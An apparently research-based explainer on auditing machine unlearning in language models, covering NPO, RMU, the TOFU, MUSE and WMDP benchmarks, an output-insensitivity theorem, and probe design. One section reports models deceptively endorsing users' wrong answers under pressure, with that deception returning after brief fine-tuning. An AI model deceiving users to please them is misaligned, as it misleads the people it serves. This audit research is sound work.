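# Probing Internal Representations for Residual Unlearned Knowledge

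## What unlearning is and why outputs cannot settle whether it worked

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows the influence of chosen training data. Interest in it grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, and a language model trained on that data may repeat it. Copyright disputes over training text and worries that a model could help someone build a weapon have added to the interest. Deleting a document from the training corpus does nothing to a model that has already learned from it. Training a new model without the document would work, but doing so for every request is far too expensive, so most researchers look for cheaper ways to edit the existing model.

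The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data whose influence should stay. The original model was trained on both, and applying an unlearning method to it produces the unlearned model. The natural comparison is a retain-only model, trained on the retain set alone, which many papers call the retrained model. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) states the goal as making the unlearned model behave like the retain-only model. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey, expresses the same goal as a minimisation problem, which is to find the output distribution closest to the retain-only model's among those a method can reach.

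Both definitions compare outputs, so a model could fully meet them and still hold information in its internal vectors that the retain-only model lacks. Residual knowledge is information about the forget set that stays in the unlearned model but does not show in its outputs. Whether it matters depends on the purpose of unlearning. Ren and colleagues distinguish methods that aim to remove knowledge from those that aim only to suppress it, and they note that data-protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for a filter for harmful answers.

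### Inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each token position has a vector of numbers called the hidden state or activation. At each position, every layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, then adds it to the position's current vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. Because later layers add to the same sum, they can cancel what earlier layers added.

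After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta that much of this literature uses, has 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

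### The methods that recur

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ of the text $y$ that follows a prompt $x$. Gradient ascent reverses this on the forget set, lowering the probability. The objective has no built-in stopping point, and Zhang and colleagues found that the model soon collapses into gibberish. GradDiff (gradient difference) adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set as a counterweight.

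Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is the fix that Zhang and colleagues propose. It minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

averaged over the forget set, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability and $\beta$ a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent times a weight, which starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the forget-set answer becomes improbable. SimNPO, from Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, drops the comparison with the original model, because that comparison spends effort on examples the original had barely memorised. It penalises the average log-probability per answer token instead.

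Refusal tuning, often labelled IDK, trains the model to reply "I don't know" to forget-set questions. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) use a hundred wordings of that reply and also train on the retain set. They tried a paired form, which rewards the refusal over the true answer, and found it unstable.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's hidden states. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) choose a fixed random unit vector $u$ and train the model to move its hidden states on forget-set text towards $c\,u$ at a chosen layer, where $c$ sets the length of the target vector. A second loss term keeps the hidden states on retain-set text near their original values. They update only the chosen layer and the two before it, and concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". In November 2026, *Forget What Comes Next*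 still counted RMU among the most widely used methods.

Every loss in this list except RMU's is a function of output probabilities. Training also changes the inner layers, but any internal change that makes the answer improbable satisfies the loss. With NPO, the gradient from an example shrinks once its answer becomes improbable, regardless of how the hidden states have changed. Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as methods intended to remove knowledge, but they review a growing body of work in which such methods suppress it instead.

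### Three benchmarks

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built *OpenUnlearning*, a shared code base for the field, on the three benchmarks they found most cited and used: TOFU, MUSE and WMDP.

TOFU contains 20 question-and-answer pairs, written by GPT-4, about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers first fine-tune a model on the whole set, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, the model could only have learned about them from the fine-tuning data. Producing the retain-only model takes just one more fine-tuning run. Maini and colleagues compare the unlearned model's preference for true over false answers on the forget set with the retain-only model's, and score the unlearned model higher the harder the two are to distinguish statistically.

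*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses two separate sets of real text, BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. For the books, the retain set is a fan encyclopedia about the same stories. Two of MUSE's six criteria recur in audits. VerbMem measures how much the model's continuation of a forget-set passage overlaps with the real continuation, and KnowMem measures how much the model's answers to questions about the text overlap with the right answers.

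WMDP, from Li and colleagues, has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote them to test knowledge close to hazardous knowledge without including the most sensitive parts. The forget set for RMU is a separate corpus of papers and code. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%, and lowered its score on a general knowledge test by one point. WMDP starts from an off-the-shelf model that learned its knowledge in pretraining, so in practice no retain-only model exists for comparison.

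### What silence leaves open

If an unlearned model gives the right answer to an obscure forget-set question, some of the knowledge has survived, but a wrong answer or a refusal does not show that the knowledge is gone. When they introduced TOFU, Maini and colleagues pointed out that a model may abstain every time someone asks about a person, and that an auditor cannot tell from this alone whether the facts are gone.

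Whether a model appears to have forgotten depends partly on the test. Dorna and colleagues report earlier work in which paraphrasing the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold. They also tested the metrics on 30 models trained with TOFU's forget-set knowledge and 30 trained without it. ROUGE, a common text-overlap score, separated the groups with an AUC of 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) scored a TOFU model unlearned with NPO at 18.6, against 26.7 for the original. When they looked for the answer anywhere in 64 random samples, the scores rose to 75.9 and 84.3. Some of those hits must be lucky guesses, and there is no retain-only figure for comparison, but the gap that looked like forgetting is small relative to these higher scores.

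Brief retraining gives a stronger hint that knowledge remains. On MUSE's news articles, NPO lowered VerbMem from 56.3 to 0.3, but 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set raised it back to 41.5. Fine-tuning on forget-set text also teaches that text afresh, so a fair comparison needs a retain-only model fine-tuned the same way. Dorna and colleagues made this comparison on TOFU and found that many unlearned models regained the knowledge faster than the retain-only model learned it.

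More prompts and samples would narrow these gaps but could not close them in every case, and there is a proof of this for one kind of case.

### Directions that the output cannot show

The theorem of Reisizadeh and colleagues concerns the last step of the network. Let $C$ be the context (the prompt and any answer tokens so far) and $R$ the hidden state after the last layer. The model computes scores $V = WR + b$, where $W$ is the unembedding and $b$ is an offset, and draws the next token $Z$ from the softmax of $V$. The variable $S$ is the sensitive content, such as the correct answer, and varies from question to question.

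Take a vector $v$ of length one and move the hidden state a distance $a$ along it. The scores change by $a\,Wv$. Suppose every entry of $Wv$ is the same number. Then every score rises or falls by the same amount, softmax multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor, and the probabilities stay exactly where they were. Real matrices will rarely be so obliging, so the theorem allows a margin:

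$$\Delta(v)=\min_{\lambda}\ \max_i\ \bigl|(Wv)_i-\lambda\bigr|\ \le\ \varepsilon .$$

Here $\lambda$ is the constant that best fits the entries of $Wv$, and $\Delta(v)$ is the largest deviation from it, which equals half the gap between the largest and smallest entries. A direction that meets the condition is $\varepsilon$-insensitive.

Any hidden state splits into parts relative to $v$:

$$R = r_0 + (\mu_S+\zeta)\,v+\xi .$$

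The vector $r_0$ is the average hidden state. The number $\mu_S$ is the average displacement along $v$ when the content is $S$, $\zeta$ is the remaining fluctuation along $v$, and $\xi$ is everything perpendicular to $v$. So far this is bookkeeping. The theorem then assumes that $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are independent of both $C$ and $S$, and that $\zeta$ follows a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$. Under those assumptions

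$$I(S;R)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\log\!\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right),\qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\ \le\ \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one yes-or-no fact at even odds carries 0.69 nats. $N(\mu_S)$ is the entropy power of $\mu_S$, a measure of spread that equals the variance when $\mu_S$ is normal.

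The lower bound comes from the coordinate of $R$ along $v$, which equals $\mu_S+\zeta$, a signal plus noise. The signal's spread relative to the noise determines how much information the coordinate carries about $S$, and this calculation does not involve the unembedding. The upper bound comes from comparing two contents $s$ and $s'$, whose scores differ by $(\mu_s-\mu_{s'})\,Wv$. Softmax cancels the part of this difference that is constant across tokens, leaving at most $\varepsilon\,|\mu_s-\mu_{s'}|$ per token. If the scores of two softmax distributions differ by at most $\delta$, their Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much distributions differ) is at most $\delta^2/2$. Averaging over pairs of contents gives $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$.

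For example, a toy model has a vocabulary of two tokens, "Lisbon" and "Oslo", and a hidden state of two numbers. Half the authors in its forget set were born in Lisbon and half in Oslo. The first number is always 1, and the second is 3 for an author born in Lisbon and −3 for one born in Oslo. The Lisbon score is twice the first number plus the second, and the Oslo score is just the second, so the second number adds equally to both scores. In a perturbed version, the second number has a weight of 1.1 in the Lisbon score and 0.9 in the Oslo score, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

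| Unembedding | Author born in | Lisbon score | Oslo score | Probability of "Lisbon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, $\varepsilon=0$ | Lisbon | 5 | 3 | 0.88 |
| Exact, $\varepsilon=0$ | Oslo | −1 | −3 | 0.88 |
| Perturbed, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Lisbon | 5.3 | 2.7 | 0.93 |
| Perturbed, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Oslo | −1.3 | −2.7 | 0.80 |

With the exact unembedding, the model answers "Lisbon" 88% of the time for everyone, so sampling can't separate the two groups, but the sign of one coordinate of the hidden state separates them perfectly. The raw scores also reveal the fact, which disappears only at the softmax. With the perturbed unembedding, a little information leaks into the outputs. The theorem caps the leak at $0.1^2\times 9 = 0.09$ nats, and direct calculation gives about 0.02, out of the 0.69 that the hidden state holds.

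The bounds also show how much content the hidden state can carry while the output reveals little of it. If $\mu_S$ is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the content is easy to read from the hidden state when $\sigma$ is much larger than $\tau$, and hard to detect in the output when $\sigma$ is much smaller than $1/\varepsilon$. With $\sigma = 3$, $\tau = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the hidden state carries at least 1.15 nats and the output at most 0.09.

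### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that a network can be in this condition, but not that gradient ascent, NPO or any other method puts one there. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained decoders on hidden states and recovered forget-set answers from several layers, which is evidence of leakage. They attribute the leakage mainly to an insensitive unembedding, but they report no value of $\varepsilon$ for a trained model. Most of the layers they decoded also come before the last one, and the theorem does not apply to those earlier layers. A later layer may cancel what an earlier one wrote into the residual stream, which would keep the answer out of the output even without an insensitive direction. When Li and colleagues ran RMU, they left the unembedding unchanged, so any such direction must have been there in the original model.

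Exact insensitivity is also rarer than the toy example suggests. An invertible two-by-two unembedding always has an exactly insensitive direction. An unembedding with 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns has one only if it sends some direction to zero or if some combination of its columns gives every token the same score. Approximate insensitivity, with a small $\varepsilon$, is more realistic. Anyone with the weights can compute $\Delta(v)$ for a given $v$.

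The assumption of independent noise fails once the context is fixed, because a transformer computes $R$ from $C$ with no randomness. Fixing the context also makes $I(S;Z\mid C)$ zero for every model, including the original, because the sampled token then depends only on the context and chance. Leaving $C$ out of the proof fixes both problems. Differences between contexts can then supply the noise, and the same upper bound holds for $I(S;Z)$, which is the proper counterpart of $I(S;R)$. The proof still needs the strong assumption that nothing perpendicular to $v$ carries information about $S$. The lower bound is also uninformative if $S$ takes only finitely many values, as birthplaces do, because $N(\mu_S)$ is then zero and the bound only guarantees that the information is not negative. The toy model shows that the information can still be positive in this case, but it has to be calculated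 directly.

The most serious limit for an auditor is the quantity $I(S;R)$ itself. Mutual information measures what a reader could infer from a hidden state given unlimited skill and full knowledge of how hidden states correspond to answers. If each question has one right answer, such a reader could infer it from a hidden state that only identifies the question. The retain-only model, which never saw the forget set, could therefore score as high as the original.

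## Choosing what the audit should look for

An auditor first names the variable that unlearning should have removed. The auditor can check any candidate against the retain-only model, which never saw the forget set. If that model would also encode the variable, finding it in the unlearned model doesn't show whether forgetting worked. An auditor can choose among at least five targets: membership (whether a text was in the forget set), topic (whether a text is about the forgotten subject), the truth of a statement, the specific answer to a question, and verbatim wording.

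### One question, five targets

Maini and colleagues give a sample question from TOFU about which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The answer in the fine-tuning data is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." TOFU also supplies a paraphrase of that answer and several false versions, including one that gives the genre as Romance. Suppose Montenegro is one of the authors the model is supposed to forget.

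| Target | What the probe has to do | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Separate this question and answer from similar ones outside all training data | Training, or unlearning, left a mark on this text |
| Topic | Separate text about Montenegro from other text | The model processed the name |
| Truth | Separate the Historical Fiction sentence from the Romance one | The hidden state reflects which statement is true |
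| Specific answer | Read the genre from the question alone | The fact is present before anyone supplies it |
| Wording | Recover the exact sentence, not just its content | The text itself survives |

The same model can pass on one row and fail on another. For example, NPO might make the exact training sentence so improbable that no trace of its wording remains, while true and false paraphrases still produce different hidden states. This model would pass an audit that checked for wording but fail one that checked for truth.

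Output scores already show such splits. When Lee and colleagues ran NPO on the MUSE news articles while also training normally on the retain set, VerbMem (overlap with the real continuation) fell to 1.2, below the retain-only model's 20.8. KnowMem (overlap with the right answers) was still 54.6, compared with 33.1 for the retain-only model and 63.9 for the original.

Ordinary forgetting during later training also removes some traces of what a model learned and leaves others. In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023), the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J lost most of its ability to recite memorised sequences within about ten updates on new text, but it still assigned higher likelihood to random word sequences it had studied than to ones it had not. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that the model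 could no longer answer any held-out question about some facts correctly, yet a plain statement of those facts kept about 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned them.

**Membership** matters most for privacy. In Lee and colleagues' example of a medical model, anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training data also learns that the patient probably has the disease. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) uses this target for unlearned TOFU and MUSE models.

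The audit is only as good as its comparison texts. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested a dataset whose members are older Wikipedia pages and whose non-members are newer ones. A classifier that saw only the text, without using a language model, caught 94.7% of members at a 5% false-alarm rate, while the best published method with access to a model caught 43.2%. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, therefore requires that someone who sees only the text could not guess which group it came from. The MUSE news articles meet this condition because Lee and colleagues divided them at random into forget, retain and holdout sets. The Harry Potter novels and the fan encyclopedia do not meet it, because a reader can tell them apart from the text alone.

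Retain-set text is a poor comparison for forget-set text, even when the two read the same. The original model trained on both sets and the retain-only model trained on just one, so a probe should separate them in the retain-only model rather than in the original. Holdout text avoids this problem because neither model trained on it.

When member and non-member texts are well matched, the signal can be small. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of released models for membership. Their probes reached an AUC of 0.78 and beat a text-only classifier when a date separated members from non-members. When both came from the same two conversation datasets, the best scores were 0.55 and 0.61. Braun found no contamination signal in four well-matched comparisons, nor in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. TOFU models see each forget-set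 answer five times during fine-tuning, which should leave a stronger trace than a single pass through a huge corpus.

A positive result may also reflect traces left by unlearning itself. The NPO variant with the low VerbMem score raised the loss on forget-set articles so much that they stood out from articles the model had never seen. This reveals that the model was trained on those articles, but it is not evidence that the model still retains their content.

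Probing for **truth** comes closer to testing knowledge, since the words of a statement don't usually reveal whether it is true. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to pick the right option in two-choice Harry Potter questions. On easy questions, the probes did as well on a model that had supposedly unlearned the books as on the original. The unlearned model could also answer such questions almost as well as the original, so the probes mostly confirmed what asking it better questions would have shown.

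The choice of false statements affects what the probe detects. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each correct answer with a wrong one that the model itself generated. If the model has unlearned the fact, it will assign the wrong answer a high likelihood and the correct one a low likelihood, so a probe could separate them by likelihood alone, even if the model no longer represents which is true. *LUMOS* also reports the average probe score on correct answers only, and a probe that labelled every answer true would get the highest possible score. Taking false answers from a fixed list and scoring them alongside the true ones avoids both problems.

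**The specific answer** is the most direct target for a fact, if the question doesn't give it away. TOFU's questions sometimes do. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 choose each author's name to suit the birthplace, gender and year of birth, so a model can often guess the birthplace from the name, and a parent's profession is a safer target. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that TOFU's retain-only model correctly answered a considerable share of forget-set questions it had never seen.

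One form of question may also miss a fact that another form reveals. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) asks both how many seconds after liftoff the space shuttle Challenger broke apart and which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. It adds indirect questions that the unlearning method never trained on, and counts a fact as forgotten only if none of them reveals it. A probe audit can apply the same rule to hidden states.

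**Wording** is the natural target in a copyright dispute, but a poor proxy for dangerous knowledge, which a model can express in other words.

### Why topic and prompt condition are weak targets

Montenegro's name appears in the question, and any competent language model will encode it, including the retain-only model and a model trained before TOFU existed. A topic probe can therefore score perfectly on a model that contains no facts about her. RMU adds to this problem because its fixed target direction could make the topic easier to detect even if every fact were gone.

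The same weakness affects any label that the prompt reveals. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, tried to remove a behaviour rather than a fact. Two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, answered questions correctly without pressure but often endorsed a user's wrong answer when a system prompt told them to please the user. Training them to keep their original answers under this pressure cut such deception from 66.6% to 0.7% on QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% on the DeepSeek model.

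Tang and Khanna then trained probes on the hidden state at the last prompt token, at every eighth layer, to separate prompts with the pressure from prompts without it. The probes scored 0.99 before unlearning and 0.93 to 0.99 after. High scores are expected because one kind of prompt contains an instruction and a wrong guess that the other lacks, and even a model that had never deceived anyone would encode that difference. The scores therefore can't show whether the tendency to deceive survived.

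The probe's accuracy also didn't reflect a large change. Tang and Khanna measured how far the pressured prompts lay along the direction that had separated the two conditions in the original model. At layer 56 of QwQ, the average went from +176 to −171 after unlearning. A new probe trained after unlearning fits the reversed arrangement and scores about the same. They suggest that these results may explain why the removal was shallow, because the models still detect the pressure and a few steps of fine-tuning can cancel a shift in the late layers. Ten steps on deceptive examples brought back most of the deception.

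A better target would be whether the original model gives in on a particular question, since the prompt does not state that. Tang and Khanna tried this and got an AUC of at most 0.68 on QwQ and 0.58 on the other model. They concluded that they could not tell from these activations whether a precursor of the behaviour survives. An auditor should therefore test the probe on the original model first. If the probe cannot find the target there, where it is known to be present, its failure on the unlearned model is not evidence that the target was removed.

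### Layer and token position

The best layer to probe varies between models, so it is not safe to choose one in advance. Dai and colleagues found the strongest membership signal around layer 20 in one model. In another, the signal peaked at the second-to-last layer and dropped at the final one. The usual solution is to train a separate probe on each layer, but reporting only the best score inflates the result. On 100 test items, a probe that guesses at random averages 50% accuracy with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the best of 32 independent guessing probes would average about 60%. The real inflation is smaller because scores from neighbouring layers are correlated. *LUMOS* avoids it by choosing the layer on a development set and reporting the result on separate test questions.

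The token position has to suit the target:

- **The last prompt token** suits a specific answer. Its hidden state can draw on the whole question but on nothing after it. A probe placed on the word "Fiction" in the answer would only read back its own input.
- **The last token of a statement** suits truth, because the model must have processed the claim. It is a bad place to look for membership. Braun points out that a hidden state computed after the correct answer can reflect how well the model predicts that answer, so an easy question may look like a memorised one. Braun reads only the question.
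- **An average over positions** suits properties of a whole text, such as membership. It dilutes anything that appears at one token, and at the embedding layer it is little more than a list of the words used. Braun includes that embedding average among the text-only controls.

With multiple-choice tests such as WMDP, an audit can also look for information about whether each answer option is correct. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) trains probes at each option to predict this, and separately examines the position just before the model gives its answer. At that later position, the hidden state may also encode the letter the model is about to output, which unlearning can change without removing the fact.

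### Splitting the data

A probe can learn the forgotten facts from its labelled training examples. Suppose the training half contains Montenegro's original answer, marked true, and the test half contains the paraphrase. The probe may have learned the combination of name and genre in training and so mark the paraphrase true, even if the model no longer links them. All paraphrases of a fact, and its false versions, should therefore be on the same side of the split.

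Splitting by person is stricter and usually better, because facts about one person overlap. In TOFU, GPT-4 was instructed to make an author's book titles fit the genre. Das and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of overlap on book excerpts. Their words-only classifier scored an AUC of 91.4% with a random split, and 80.3% when no author appeared on both sides. If the target is a genre, every genre still has to appear in both halves, but with different authors.

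Duplicates can be hard to spot. Tang and Khanna built 1,359 examples for one model and 2,760 for the other, mostly from a source that repeated its questions. The source supplied only 648 and 1,033 distinct questions, respectively, so they removed the overlap question by question before testing. Shuffled labels and paraphrase nulls can reveal some remaining leaks but cannot fix a bad split.

### How many items

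Suppose a probe gets 60% of yes-or-no items right, where guessing gives 50%. With $n$ independent items, the approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$0.60 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40}{n}} .$$

With 100 items, the 95% confidence interval for an observed accuracy of 60% runs from 50.4% to 69.6%, which barely excludes guessing and is also compatible with a strong signal. With 1,000 items, it runs from 57.0% to 63.0%. If the true accuracy is 60%, an audit with 100 items has only about an even chance of excluding 50%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 200 items.

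Comparing the model with a retain-only model requires more test items. For the same 80% chance of distinguishing 60% from 55%, the audit needs about 1,500 items per model if the two sets of items are independent. Testing both models on the same items usually reduces this number.

These figures are for independent items. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) requires that near-duplicates and repeated samples from one source item count once. TOFU's largest forget set has 400 questions, 20 about each of 20 authors. If results for the same author have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides 400 by $1+19\times0.1$, leaving the equivalent of 138 independent questions. The interval around 60% then widens from about ±5 points to about ±8. The smallest forget set covers two authors, too few for any general conclusion.

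An average can also hide which facts survived. A score of 60% could mean that every fact is faintly readable, or that a fifth of the facts are perfectly readable and the probe guesses on the rest. The difference matters to someone whose address is in that fifth. Shihab and colleagues studied how many items are needed to detect such partial traces in benchmark contamination, and found that the number roughly quadruples when the affected share halves. Their simple formula was unreliable at the small sample sizes it gave, and simulating the actual test worked better. Testing several paraphrases of each fact adds few independent items, but it helps distinguish the two cases, because the probe should get a perfectly readable fact right in nearly every wording.

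## Training probes on the unlearned model's hidden states

After choosing a target, a token position and a data split, the auditor trains the probe, usually starting with a linear one, which predicts the target from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. The model's own weights stay frozen, because training them too would teach the model the forget set again, and a high score would then show only that the model can relearn it.

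### Fitting a linear probe

For a yes-or-no target, such as whether a statement is true, the steps are:

1. Run every labelled item through the frozen model and save the hidden state at the chosen token in each layer. A single pass yields all the layers.
2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate on the training items, and rescale every item with those values.
3. Fit one logistic regression per layer on the training items.
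4. Pick the layer and the settings on a development set, then score the test items once.
5. Repeat all of this for the original model and, if there is one, the retain-only model, fitting a new probe each time. A probe fitted to the original may fail on the unlearned model just because training has shifted the hidden states.

Logistic regression looks for a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ that minimise

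$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\bigl[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,\qquad p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h_i+b)}} .$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state for item $i$, $y_i$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and $p_i$ is the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true. The last term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

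Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and the training set has one true statement at $(2, 1)$ and one false statement at $(-1, 1)$. With all weights at zero, the probe gives both statements a 0.5 probability of being true. One step of gradient descent with step size 1 and no penalty moves $w$ to $(0.75, 0)$ and leaves $b$ at 0. The second number gets no weight because it is the same for both statements. The probability is now 0.82 for the true statement and 0.32 for the false one. A held-out statement at $(1.2, -3)$ scores $0.75\times1.2=0.9$, which gives a probability of 0.71, so the probe labels it true.

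Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so a probe can easily fit noise. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can reproduce any yes-or-no labelling of up to 4,097 points if the points are in general position. TOFU's largest forget set has 400 questions, so a probe could classify every training item correctly even if the labels were random. Only accuracy on held-out items can therefore show whether the hidden states still encode the unlearned knowledge.

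If the target has several possible values, the probe has one weight vector per value and a softmax over the resulting scores.

### Probing without labels

A contrastive probe dispenses with the labels. The best-known version is Contrast-Consistent Search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. The auditor writes each two-choice question out twice, once claiming that the first option is right and once that the second is. Exactly one claim is true, so the probe's probabilities for them, $p^+$ and $p^-$, should add up to 1. Training minimises

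$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

averaged over the questions. Without the second term, the probe could satisfy the objective by answering 0.5 to everything. That answer now costs 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 cost only $0.01+0.04=0.05$. Before training, the auditor subtracts from each group of claims its own average hidden state, so that the probe can't simply detect which option the text names.

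This objective does not depend on which claim is true, so a probe that gets every question wrong has the same loss as one that gets every question right, and the auditor needs a few labels to tell them apart. Using so few labels is useful in an unlearning audit because the probe has little chance to learn the forgotten facts during training. However, the probe may instead learn any other property that differs between the two claims, such as which option the model is inclined to pick.

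### Early results on language models

Lynch and colleagues used both kinds of probe on a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned in 2023 to forget Harry Potter. The fine-tuning text replaced names and details from the books with generic ones. The unlearned model scored 77% lower than the original on a test of how much Harry Potter content a model's continuations contain.

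The probes, one per layer, read the hidden state at the last token and used a set of 1,239 trivia questions. On easy questions, the supervised probes did equally well on both models and were clearly more accurate than the original model's own answers. On hard questions, the unlearned model's probes were slightly less accurate than the original's, but both were still more accurate than the original model's answers. The contrastive probes were less reliable. On easy questions they reached similar accuracy on both models, but on the unlearned model their accuracy dropped sharply at some layers, and Lynch and colleagues suspect that they had picked up some other feature. On hard questions they barely matched the models' own answers.

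The hard questions give better evidence of residual knowledge than the easy ones. Wrong options in the easy set are less plausible and less related to Harry Potter, so a probe could often find the right option by detecting which one fits the books. This requires only a general impression of the setting, which a model could keep after losing most of the facts. No comparable language model trained without any Harry Potter was available to show how accurate a probe could be with only a general impression.

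Li and colleagues reported the opposite result for RMU. They trained a four-way linear probe on half of the WMDP questions to predict the letter of the correct answer, and tested it on the other half. The probe did only slightly better than chance at every layer, for biology and cybersecurity and across model sizes. Despite their caveat about obfuscation, they concluded that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially".

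RMU's design gives a reason to doubt that conclusion. RMU updates only three layers. The layers before them compute exactly what they did in the original model, so probes there would have the same near-chance accuracy on the original model, and that accuracy can't be a sign of removal. The layers after them also keep their original weights but receive distorted input. If those weights hold any of the knowledge, RMU has blocked access to it without removing it.

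The differences between questions may also be small compared with RMU's long target vector. Subtracting the mean and rescaling each coordinate, as in step 2 above, removes the part the hidden states share. Without that step, a probe could score near chance for numerical reasons alone.

In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) adopted the four-way WMDP probe but trained it on the model's output scores instead of its hidden states. Those scores are a linear function of the last hidden state, so the probe can do no better than a linear probe on that state, and it gives no information about earlier layers. Their unlearning method, ECO, leaves the model's weights unchanged. A separate classifier flags prompts about the forgotten topic, and ECO corrupts the vectors that represent those prompts before the model processes them. Liu and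 colleagues acknowledge that anyone with the weights can skip both steps and recover the original model. An auditor with that access therefore has no unlearned model to probe. They treat chance accuracy as success because they assume a model trained only on the retained data would score at chance, which nobody can check on WMDP.

### Image classifiers, where a retain-only model exists

Small image classifiers take little compute to retrain, so researchers can make that comparison. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made networks unlearn whole classes, such as all the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet. Then they froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its last-layer features, using labelled images of every class, including the unlearned ones.

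The table gives that classifier's percentage accuracy on test images of the forgotten classes. Random-label trains the network on wrong labels for the forget set, and SalUn does the same while changing only the most relevant weights. UNSIR uses artificial noise to damage the network's accuracy on the forgotten classes, then repairs its accuracy on the rest. SCRUB pushes the network's predictions away from the original network's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. NegGrad+ is gradient ascent with a retain loss. The networks' own accuracy on the forgotten classes was below 6% except in two UNSIR cases, where it reached 9.7% and 14.6% on the larger forget sets.

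| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-10, 3 classes | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 1 class | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 66.1 |
| Retain-only | 77.4 | 67.3 | 85.2 | 60.9 | 46.4 | 30.4 |
| Random-label | 92.5 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 72.1 | 58.0 | 57.8 |
| SalUn | 92.6 | 89.6 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 55.6 | 56.5 |
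| UNSIR | 85.3 | 70.6 | 73.6 | 67.6 | 61.2 | 61.1 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 78.2 | 72.4 | 66.9 | 56.0 | 56.9 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | 73.9 | 67.2 | 62.3 | 58.0 | 54.7 |

Many of these models seem to have forgotten very little when compared with the original. Random-label unlearning reduced the network's own accuracy on CIFAR-10 aeroplanes from 94% to zero, yet a linear probe reached 92.5%. But a probe also reached 77.4% on features from the retain-only network, which was never trained on that class. Features learned from birds, ships and lorries evidently help to recognise aeroplanes, and the probe learns the rest from its own training images.

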